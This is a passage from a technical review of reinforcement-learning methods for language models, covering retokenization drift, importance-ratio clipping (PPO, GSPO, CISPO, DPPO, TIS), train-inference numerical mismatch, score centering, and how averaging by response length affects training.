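All these ratios require the exact tokens the model sampled. Agent software often passes text between programs instead, so the trainer has to turn the text back into tokens. *No More Retokenization Drift*, an October 2025 post from vLLM about its software for running language models, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING". The tokenizer later splits the same word into "HAV" and "ING", so training updates the probabilities of two tokens that the model didn't choose. The trainer also computes the probability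 of every later token from a different prefix.

The post lists two causes besides splitting. First, software may parse a tool call into a data object and write it out again with different spacing. If the software also repairs a formatting error, the model is never penalised for the mistake. Second, generation and training may use different templates to mark the turns of a conversation.

An importance ratio can't correct the mismatch caused by re-encoding. Suppose a model writes "H", "AVING" 1% of the time and "HAV", "ING" 0.01% of the time. Re-encoding turns both into "HAV", "ING", which then appears in 1.01% of the training samples, 101 times as often as the model writes it. If the weights haven't changed, the ratio for "HAV", "ING" is exactly 1, so it corrects nothing. The right denominator would be the total probability of every token string that becomes "HAV", "ING" after re-encoding,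 which is hard to compute for whole responses. The example is extreme, since models usually write the canonical split, but a long episode has many places where a mismatch could occur.

The remedy is to store the tokens. From version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token numbers of both prompt and response along with the text. Later guides, Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* and one from LMSYS (2026), treat storing tokens as a basic requirement for training agents and call it "token-in, token-out". He and Xie compared training with and without the original tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved maths problems with a Python tool. Without them, scores rose at first and then training collapsed before step 50. The comparison covers one model and one task, so it doesn't show how often drift is this harmful. For episodes with many turns, Prime Intellect built software that appends each new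 message to the stored tokens, so the model's earlier output is never tokenized again.

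## Experiments on correcting for a different version of the model

Exact importance ratios are too noisy for long responses, so most training methods limit them. These methods differ in whether they drop tokens with large ratios from the update or only cap their weight, and in whether they apply the limit to each token or to the whole response. Experiments suggest that the limit matters more than the ratio when samples are only a few updates old. But many training runs collapse because the program that generates responses and the program that trains on them compute different probabilities from the same weights.

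### PPO's clipping

For a token with importance ratio $\rho_t$ and advantage $A$, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A common choice is $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose the advantage is positive and the ratio has reached 1.3. The two terms are then $1.3A$ and $1.2A$, and the minimum is $1.2A$. This is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the token drops out of the update. If the ratio is 0.7 instead, the minimum is $0.7A$, which still depends on the policy, so training can raise the probability of a good token that has become less likely. With a negative advantage, the rule is reversed. The gradient for one token is therefore

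$$m_t\,\rho_t\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } \rho_t > 1+\epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } \rho_t < 1-\epsilon, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the same program computes both probabilities, every ratio is 1 on the first mini-batch after sampling, so clipping has no effect. On later mini-batches, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further outside the clipping range, but updates for other tokens can still move it well outside.

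### GSPO and CISPO

Alibaba's Qwen team introduced group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) in 2025, largely to stabilise the training of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. GSPO replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

$$\bar\rho(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\rho_t\Big).$$

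$\bar\rho$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so 1,000 ratios of 1.01 give a weight of 1.01 instead of their product, about 21,000. Every token in the response gets the same weight, and if $\bar\rho$ leaves the allowed range in the wrong direction, the whole response contributes nothing to the gradient.

Taking the root keeps the ratio manageable, but the correction is no longer exact. It also makes the clipping range depend on the response's length. With an upper limit of 1.0008, a response of 1,000 tokens can become about 2.2 times as likely before GSPO drops it, while one of 10,000 tokens can become about 3,000 times as likely.

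CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in 2025, goes back to token ratios but clips only the weight:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The training software treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number, so no token loses its gradient. The table compares the factor in front of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ under the two methods, with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

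| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| +1 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| −1 | 3 | −3 | −1.2 |

CISPO was designed for the case in the second row. Rare tokens that begin a new line of reasoning often have large ratios after a few updates, and PPO then stops learning from them. The third row shows a drawback of CISPO, which keeps lowering a token's probability after it has already halved. In the last row, PPO puts no limit on the weight.

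### Training without the weights

Methods normally combine clipping and weighting, so a method's success doesn't show which one caused it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately by keeping PPO's mask $m_t$ and removing the ratio $\rho_t$ from the gradient. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school maths with samples of various ages, up to 23 updates old in one setting. The versions with and without the ratio performed almost identically, while plain REINFORCE, which has neither the ratio nor the mask, collapsed.

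With a clipping range of 0.4–3 instead of 0.8–1.2, training without the ratio was faster and remained stable, except when all the samples came from the initial model. Raising the learning rate with the narrower range didn't produce the same gain, so the improvement didn't come only from taking larger steps.

A preliminary test applied the same idea to GSPO, training the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition-style maths. The generator received new weights every eight updates. Training curves with and without the whole-response ratio mostly overlapped, and Yao, Chen and colleagues concluded that the ratio is probably not essential to GSPO.

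That conclusion is plausible, but this test was very unlikely to contradict it, because the allowed range for the ratio was only 0.9994 to 1.0008. For a response inside that range, deleting the ratio changes the weight by less than 0.1%. Some responses outside the range also stay in the update, because PPO-style clipping only blocks movement in one direction. The test shows that GSPO can do without a weight that is nearly always close to 1. Neither version had an accurate correction for the whole response, so the test doesn't show what effect one would have.

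The same paper gives an example where leaving out the weights does matter. Three one-token responses score 0, 0.8 and 1, and an old policy produces them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, for an average score of 0.58. Without weights, the push on the second response's logit is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132, and the push on the best response's logit is only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. If training keeps reusing samples from that old policy, it settles on the second-best response. With exact weights and a current policy that gives all three the same probability, the pushes would be 0.067 for the second response and 0.133 for the best. Regularly refreshing the samples largely avoids this problem, because a response that training has made more likely soon appears more often.

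### Identical weights, different probabilities

Even a perfectly synchronised system may not be on-policy, because the generation and training programs perform the same sums in different orders, and computer arithmetic rounds after each step. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The next number above 2 in this format is 2.015625. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 gives a result halfway between them, which rounds back to 2, so adding it twice, one addition at a time, still gives 2. But if the program first adds 0.0078125 to itself and then adds the result to 2, the total is 2.015625.

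Generation processes one token at a time, while training processes the whole response at once, so rounding differences arise throughout the network. They are larger when the generator uses a lower-precision format to save time. In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert during generation than in training.

The importance ratio can be split to keep this gap separate from the age of the sample. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the generator recorded, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the training program computes with the same old weights. Then

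$$\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{different programs}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{different weights}}.$$

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a system in which the numerical mismatch between the training and inference programs can be switched off. It shows that small disagreements about the probabilities of individual tokens can cause training to collapse without any other source of off-policy error. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also reached a lower reward over 100 steps when the two programs used different arithmetic.

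### The Qwen team's training runs

Zheng and colleagues tested their first-order approximation in a series of runs that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 maths problems, with pass-or-fail rewards and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They ran the generator in an 8-bit format and the trainer in a 16-bit one to make the gap between the two programs large.

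In the on-policy runs, the second factor was always 1, so the weight corrected only for the difference between programs. The basic policy gradient with this weight was the most stable method tested. When the weight was removed, training collapsed quickly and the model's choices became much less varied. This result is consistent with the finding that training can work without importance weights, because Yao, Chen and colleagues studied the age of samples, not the difference between programs.

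Zheng and colleagues then kept each update at 1,024 responses but sampled enough responses at a time for two, four or eight updates. With these larger batches, training needed both PPO-style clipping on the second factor and Routing Replay, which makes the trainer reuse the experts chosen for each token during sampling. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early if either was left out.

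Routing Replay comes in two forms. R2 reuses the experts that the training program chose with the old weights, and R3 reuses those that the generator chose. R2 did better with two updates per batch, but R3 did better with four and eight, where R2 eventually became unstable. Both forms make the training program optimise a slightly different model from the one that will later generate text, though R2 leaves the first mini-batch unaffected. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this exception matters most when there are few updates per batch.

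Each comparison changes only one safeguard, so its effect is fairly easy to isolate. But all the comparisons use a mixture-of-experts model with an 8-bit generator, so they don't measure how much clipping would matter if the two programs gave the same probabilities. The paper also criticises CISPO based on the runs without clipping. Those runs resemble CISPO because every token kept its gradient and each token's weight was capped. However, the cap was 5, far looser than CISPO's usual range, so the runs are only indirect evidence against CISPO.

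### Limiting the change in probability

Whether PPO drops a token depends strongly on the token's initial probability. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) compares two changes. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves only about 1% of the total probability, but PPO clips it because the ratio of new to old probability is 100. PPO allows a drop from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19% of the total probability, because the ratio is 0.81.

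PPO's range is meant to limit how far the next-token distribution has changed, and the connection is

$$D_{\text{TV}}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s_t),\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\left[\left|\frac{\pi(v \mid s_t)}{\mu(v \mid s_t)} - 1\right|\right],$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. PPO in effect estimates this average from the one token that was sampled. The method in Qi and colleagues, called DPPO, keeps the one-sided form of PPO's mask but bases it on the change in probability. In the simplest version, it drops a token if the update would push it further from the old policy and $|\pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu(y_t \mid s_t)|$ already exceeds a threshold.

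Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve all of them. DPPO came close to a perfect score. Policy gradients with token-level ratios and no mask collapsed, whether or not the ratios were capped, and the gap between generator and trainer grew before the collapse. The Qwen team's method, whose clipping compares the current policy with probabilities recomputed by the trainer, also collapsed. DPPO collapsed too when Qi and colleagues changed it to use those recomputed probabilities.

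To find the cause, they started from the unstable method without a mask and looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilize it. Training became stable when they blocked only updates that would further lower a token's probability in a response with a negative advantage, once that probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The 0.5 threshold blocked at most 0.5% of updates, so a few extreme reductions seem to cause most of the harm from shared negative advantages. But the test used one small model, and it doesn't show whether the tokens in those updates were sound or mistaken.

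Limits on rare tokens appear to slow learning rather than protect it. When Qi and colleagues removed PPO's limits for tokens with probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned much faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the model's outputs then became too uniform and its scores fell.

In larger maths runs with 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, DPPO trained faster and more stably than GRPO with a raised upper limit. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, DPPO without Routing Replay also beat the older methods that used it, so replay may be less necessary than the Qwen runs suggest.

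DPPO also outperformed GRPO when the reward came from a model trained on preferences. It reached higher reward-model scores, and reached them faster, on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. This shows that DPPO optimised the learned score better, which does not necessarily mean that people would prefer its answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, the Qwen model trained with DPPO won 80.9% of comparisons after an adjustment for length.

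### Truncated importance sampling

A direct way to correct for the gap between programs is to multiply each token's gradient by the first factor of the ratio. Rare tokens can make this factor very large, so Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed a cap in August 2025:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)},\; C\right).$$

Yao, Liu and colleagues call this truncated importance sampling (TIS). They demonstrated it on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and several open-source training libraries soon adopted it. The formula resembles CISPO's, but TIS was designed for differences between programs, whereas CISPO applies its clipping to differences between weights. Many later papers use a single capped ratio that covers both.

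The cap reduces noise but introduces a bias. Suppose the generator gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.01. The token then appears a tenth as often as it would under the trainer, so it needs a weight of 10 to correct for this. With $C = 2$, its weight is capped at 2, a fifth of the correct value.

Results differ on how much capping the ratios affects stability. In the stability test by Qi and colleagues, runs with capped ratios collapsed earlier than runs with uncapped ones. They suspect that the cap reduces the influence of rare tokens, much as PPO's clipping does. The Qwen runs used a cap of 5 throughout and remained stable with the other safeguards in place. The two studies used different models, caps and masks, so capping itself may not explain the different results.

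### Score centering

When the generator and the trainer disagree, policy gradients move the model even if there is nothing to learn. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, show this by splitting the average update in two. At a prefix $s$, let $g_v = \nabla_\theta\log\pi(v \mid s)$ be the gradient for token $v$, and let $\bar g$ be its average over the generator's choices:

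$$\bar g = \sum_v \mu(v \mid s)\,g_v.$$

For any two random quantities, the average of their product equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The average update for the next token is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R\,g_{y_t}\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\bar g}_{\text{drift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\big(R,\,g_{y_t}\big)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The covariance depends on which tokens tend to lead to high rewards. The drift term depends only on the average reward at that prefix. If $\mu = \pi$, then $\bar g = 0$ and the drift vanishes, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. Otherwise, the derivative of the softmax shows that the drift on the logit of token $v$ is

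$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\big(\mu(v \mid s) - \pi(v \mid s)\big),$$

so a positive average reward pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the generator's.

Suppose the trainer gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, but the generator gives A 0.52. If every response earns a reward of 1, the logit that controls the choice should not change on average, yet it gets an average push of 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = +0.02 towards A. The system then copies the trainer's new weights to the generator, and the same numerical bias again raises the generator's probability of A above the trainer's. Small errors in one direction can therefore accumulate over many updates. If the generator were a fixed model, the trainer's probabilities would come to match it and the push would stop. This explains why ordinary supervised training on another model's text is stable despite a much larger mismatch, since that text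 stays the same.

GRPO's baseline reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because the baseline is an average for the whole prompt and the drift depends on the average advantage at each prefix. After the miscopied number in the earlier example, the average advantage is −0.4, so the drift pushes the trainer away from the generator. Using the exact value of each prefix as the baseline would cancel the drift, so better credit assignment would also make training less sensitive to numerical differences between the trainer and the generator.

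Score centering achieves the same cancellation without a value network. It replaces $g_{y_t}$ with $g_{y_t} - \bar g$, which averages to zero under the generator and leaves only the covariance. If A earns 1 and B earns 0 in the example above, the uncorrected update averages 0.26 and the centred one averages 0.2496, while the correct value is 0.25. A small error remains because the covariance is still measured on the generator's samples. Exact importance ratios would remove that error, but they add noise, and capping them brings back some drift.

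Computing $\bar g$ exactly requires the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each step. Storing these probabilities for a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin instead store the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each step and estimate the rest from the trainer. This approximation matched the exact version in their tests and added less than 1% to the running time.

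The first experiment trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a fixed random offset added to the generator's weights. TIS was stable with the smallest offset but collapsed at about step 180 with the medium one and step 40 with the largest. DPPO collapsed with all three, at about steps 160, 80 and 20 from smallest to largest. With the largest offset, only runs with score centering remained stable. This test favours score centering, which was designed to remove persistent biases such as a fixed offset.

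The tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base used a more realistic source of mismatch, a generator that stores numbers with fewer bits. All methods had the same objective and differed only in the correction. The table gives accuracy on the training problems. The KV cache holds the generator's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Generator | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58%, stable | Similar to no correction | Similar to no correction |
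| 4-bit floating-point KV cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, 4-bit integer KV cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The middle row shows no meaningful difference between TIS and score centering. The clear win comes only with a generator that few developers would choose. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe to imitate in a short run what a mild mismatch might do in a long one. That fits their account of accumulating drift, but they didn't test a mild mismatch in a long run.

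Their first row also seems to conflict with the Qwen runs, where training with an 8-bit generator collapsed quickly without a correction. But the Qwen responses were much longer, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the two systems may have had quite different numerical gaps even though both used 8 bits.

Removing drift is not enough when the samples come from an older version of the model. When the small model's generator received new weights only every 64 updates, score centering worked better with TIS or a similar ratio-based correction than alone. PPO did not collapse in this test, though it did with the 8-bit generator. This makes sense because PPO's range was designed for changes in the policy, not for rounding errors.

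### Removing the mismatch

Marek and Ryabinin justify their method partly by arguing that eliminating the mismatch is impractical because it would make generation much slower. Recent results suggest that this claim is too strong. In August 2026, vLLM's *IsoExec* aligned the two programs for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with 25% overhead over a 50-step run. By October, vLLM and a trainer could produce identical probabilities for every sampled token on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 8.7% lower generation throughput (Shen, Hu and colleagues, *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, 2026). In November, Zhang, Chai and colleagues reported exact agreement across 64 Google TPU chips.

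The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the overhead fell by two thirds in two months. Alignment also takes specialised work, because programmers have to make additions happen in a fixed order within each chip and between chips. Shen and colleagues now have an AI agent do this work for each new model, which should make it less of an obstacle.

Even when the generation and training programs are aligned, samples can still come from an older version of the model. Shen and colleagues describe REINFORCE Zero, a method from Nvidia and Inferact for systems that generate and train at the same time. It aligns the programs and then weights each token by its ordinary importance ratio, without clipping or rejecting samples. The reasoning is that changes in the model's parameters alter the probabilities smoothly, so ratios can correct for them, whereas numerical mismatch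 fluctuates and still causes problems when ratios are used.

REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates. It also learned from samples that were 64 weight versions old on tool-use tasks, and 2 and 8 versions old on maths. Training steps ran 2.4 times as fast as in a synchronous system, but that system also had aligned programs, so the comparison doesn't measure any time that alignment adds.

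Qi and colleagues concluded from the earlier collapses that a limit on policy change is essential even at very small learning rates, but their unclipped runs also had mismatched programs. REINFORCE Zero had no such limit and remained stable, which suggests that clipping had partly been protecting training from numerical errors. The models and tasks differ, so a controlled comparison would still need to train the same model with and without clipping, and with matched and mismatched programs, at the same lag.

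Aligned programs also have to use the same arithmetic. A developer who runs the generator with 4-bit numbers to save money and the trainer with 16-bit numbers will still need a correction such as TIS or score centering.

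## Experiments on the weight given to long and short responses

Training software combines the token terms from many responses into one update. It often averages them by dividing by the length of each response, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. In experiments, this rule tends to make wrong answers longer, but the choice of rule has had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. Responses can also get longer because longer reasoning solves more problems, or because a reward model overrates long answers, and few experiments separate these causes.

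### Three averaging rules

The exact policy gradient multiplies a response's advantage by the sum of its token gradients, with no division by length. Practical methods rescale this sum. For $G$ fresh responses with lengths $T_1, \dots, T_G$, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i\,A_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{T_i},\;\; \frac{1}{\bar T}\;\text{ or }\;\frac{1}{C}.$$

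The original GRPO uses $1/T_i$, which averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages over all the tokens together, which amounts to dividing by the mean length $\bar T$. Dr. GRPO, introduced by Liu, Chen and colleagues in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), divides by a fixed constant $C$, such as the maximum response length, and also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

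Suppose two wrong responses, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Per-response averaging pushes each token down by 0.01 in the short response and by 0.001 in the long one, so it penalizes the long response a tenth as much per token. If both responses are correct, with an advantage of +1, it pushes each token up by the same amounts, so it reinforces the short response ten times as much per token. The table shows the size of the push under each rule, with $C = 2{,}000$.

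| Rule | Per token, 100-token response | Per token, 1,000-token response | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response (GRPO) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 and 1 |
| Per token (DAPO) | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.18 and 1.82 |
| Fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 and 0.5 |

Per-token averaging and dividing by a fixed constant both weight every token equally within a single prompt, so there they differ only in step size. Across prompts, they can also differ in how they weight tokens, because DAPO's published formula averages separately for each prompt, which gives each token less weight on prompts with long responses.

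### What dividing by length optimises

The smaller penalty per token doesn't by itself prove that training favours long failures. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a longer response also has more token terms to add up, and in the table the totals under per-response averaging are indeed equal. The identity behind the policy gradient gives a cleaner argument. If we hold the baseline fixed, then

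$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{A(y)}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{A(y)}{T}\Big].$$

Per-response averaging therefore maximises the expected advantage per token. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token at 100 tokens and −0.001 at 1,000, so the objective favours the longer one. Subtracting a baseline $b$ also changes the expected gradient, because $b/T$ depends on the tokens that determine the length $T$.

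Suppose a model has made a mistake that guarantees a wrong answer, and it can either stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000, each with probability 0.5. The answer is wrong either way, so the exact gradient on the logit for continuing is 0.25 × (−1 + 1) = 0. Per-response averaging gives 0.25 × (−0.001 + 0.01) = +0.00225, so training makes the model more likely to continue. If the answer is already certain to be correct, the sign reverses and training makes the model more likely to stop.

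The rule pushes correct responses to be shorter and wrong ones to be longer, so it does not have a fixed effect on average length. The push is stronger at short lengths. Suppose correct responses have 100 or 200 tokens, wrong ones have 1,000 or 2,000, and their advantages are equal in size and opposite in sign. The push towards shorter correct responses is then ten times as strong as the push towards longer wrong ones. The clearest prediction is that wrong responses will get longer relative to correct ones.

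*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that long responses dominate the batch under per-token averaging. Long responses do get a larger share of the update, but this is also true of the exact gradient, which has one term for every token. The larger share lowers the probability of long wrong responses as strongly as it raises that of long correct ones. It can still make updates noisier, which is a reasonable argument for limiting it.

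Software may split one agent run into several training samples, which complicates the weighting. In an example from *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), run A has two samples of 50 and 100 tokens, run B has three samples of 30 tokens each, and run C has one sample of 40 tokens. Averaging per sample gives run B half the total weight, though it has only 32% of the tokens. The split often has incidental causes, such as re-encoding the text, so *Agent Lightning v1.0* recommends pooling each run's tokens and then weighting the runs equally. The weights then no longer depend on the number of samples, but dividing by the run's length brings back the bias towards long failures.

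### Comparisons between the rules

*DAPO* gives two reasons for per-token averaging. With per-response averaging, the model learns too little from good long solutions, and training fails to suppress the gibberish and repetition that often fill very long ones. *DAPO* tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems, adding one technique at a time. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 30% with plain GRPO and 41% after three other changes. Per-token averaging raised it to 42%, and a change in how prompts were selected then raised it to 50%. One point on a 30-problem test is weak evidence of better accuracy. *DAPO* justifies per-token averaging mainly by more stable training and healthier growth in length, but the run already had an explicit penalty for overlong responses when per-token averaging was added.

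Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths with pass-or-fail rewards. Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, responses grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO. Responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also grew less with Dr. GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, these runs don't show how much of the difference came from the length division.

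Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the length division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. This matters because other groups had used such code to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth in response length, which many people took as a sign of better reasoning.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) gives more direct evidence about wrong answers. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, per-response averaging left wrong responses much longer than correct ones, and training was unstable. Another method that divides by length had the same problem. Training was stable on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate a reasoning model's solutions. This is probably because its responses varied less in length, which made the weights $1/T_i$ more even. The standard deviation of length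 among responses to one prompt was 45% of the mean for this model, compared with 110% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

*RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that training on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. This fits the prediction that wrong responses push the model toward longer outputs, but the difference could also come from other things the model learns from them.

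*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the averaging rule. It also tested a compromise that averages over tokens separately for responses with positive and negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each group. The table gives mean accuracy over six maths and coding benchmarks, at its peak and at step 500, the last step.

| Model and training problems | Per response | Per token | Balanced |
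|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

Per-token averaging peaked higher in three of the four settings, but per-response averaging finished higher in three. Huang and colleagues conclude that per-token averaging suits the 7-billion-parameter model and per-response averaging the smaller one. The table only loosely supports this, because each model has an exception. The compromise finished best in three settings, though by less than half a point in two of them.

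They argue that per-token averaging is also biased, because if wrong responses are twice as long as correct ones, the negative side of the update gets twice the weight. The exact gradient has this property too, so it is better described as a possible source of instability than as a bias. As evidence, they show that the per-token loss drifts well above zero during training. But on fresh samples that loss is the negative of the length-weighted average advantage, so it is positive whenever wrong responses are longer, even if the gradient is exactly right.

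### Length bias in GSPO

GSPO weights each response by the geometric mean of its token ratios, $\bar\rho$. The gradient of this mean contains the same division by length:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\bar\rho = \bar\rho\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) multiply each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. They compare this method, LUSPO, with GSPO on two text models.

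| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 11.8% | 11.2% | 2,611 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 14.7% | 13.9% | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 76.7% | 59.2% | 6,757 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 83.6% | 76.3% | 11,014 tokens |

Removing the division made responses over 50% longer here, but curbed their growth in the Dr. GRPO experiments. Both results are possible because the division favours short responses among correct answers and long ones among wrong answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues suggest that GSPO's clipping drops more wrong responses than correct ones, so the push towards short correct answers dominates. This would also explain why GSPO shortened the responses of a vision-language model while GRPO, which has the same division, lengthened them. The explanation is plausible,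 but the experiments didn't test it directly, because they varied the loss and the data but not the clipping range.

The accuracy gains are larger than those from changing GRPO's averaging rule. They could come from longer reasoning, better token weighting, or both. Comparing GSPO and LUSPO at equal response lengths would help separate these explanations.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, chose the opposite remedy for a trillion-parameter model. They first summed the loss over all tokens to encourage long reasoning, then switched to per-response averaging to stop responses from growing without limit. They also fine-tuned the base model on shortened solutions between the two stages, and they dropped the KL penalty, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging rule.

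### Why responses get longer

Measuring the effect of the averaging rule requires changing only that rule and reporting the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately, on the same prompts. The overall average length can hide the bias, because shorter correct responses can offset longer wrong ones. The average can also move because the mix of prompts or the share of correct responses changed.

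Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model with GSPO on different problems while keeping the loss fixed, which tests the effect of the reward. Response length collapsed when they trained on one set of visual questions, but grew when they added maths problems that needed more reasoning. Both runs used the same averaging rule, so the difference came from the training problems.

Extra length doesn't always help. Nohara and colleagues trained several models with length penalties of different strengths. Without a penalty, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 19.5% on AIME 2024 and used over 12,000 tokens per response. With the best penalty, it scored 24.7% with about 6,600. Both runs used per-token averaging, so removing the division by length isn't enough to prevent unhelpful growth. But on the harder AIME 2025, the same model's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 21.5% as responses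 got longer. Where accuracy fell, the model's most frequent answer to each problem still became more accurate, but individual responses differed from it more often.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, measure wasted length on a fixed set of problems that the model already solves at least 87.5% of the time. They compare its mean response length on these problems with the shortest mean length at any checkpoint that was accurate enough. After 400 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 40–45% more tokens than that minimum, with little change in accuracy on these problems. Training only on hard problems raised the excess to 50–58%, and overall accuracy improved by 11.8 points either way.

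The averaging rule can't act directly on a problem the model always solves, because every advantage in the group is zero. But updates from harder problems still change the answers to easy ones through the shared parameters. Wan and colleagues reduced the extra length on easy problems by training the model, on fully solved problems, to stay close to a running average of its own recent versions. In a longer run, this cut responses to easy problems from 997 tokens to 859, while responses to hard problems grew from 2,329 to 2,511. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.2%, so the extra tokens on easy problems were unnecessary. Repeating the experiment under each averaging rule would show how much of that extra length comes from dividing by response length.

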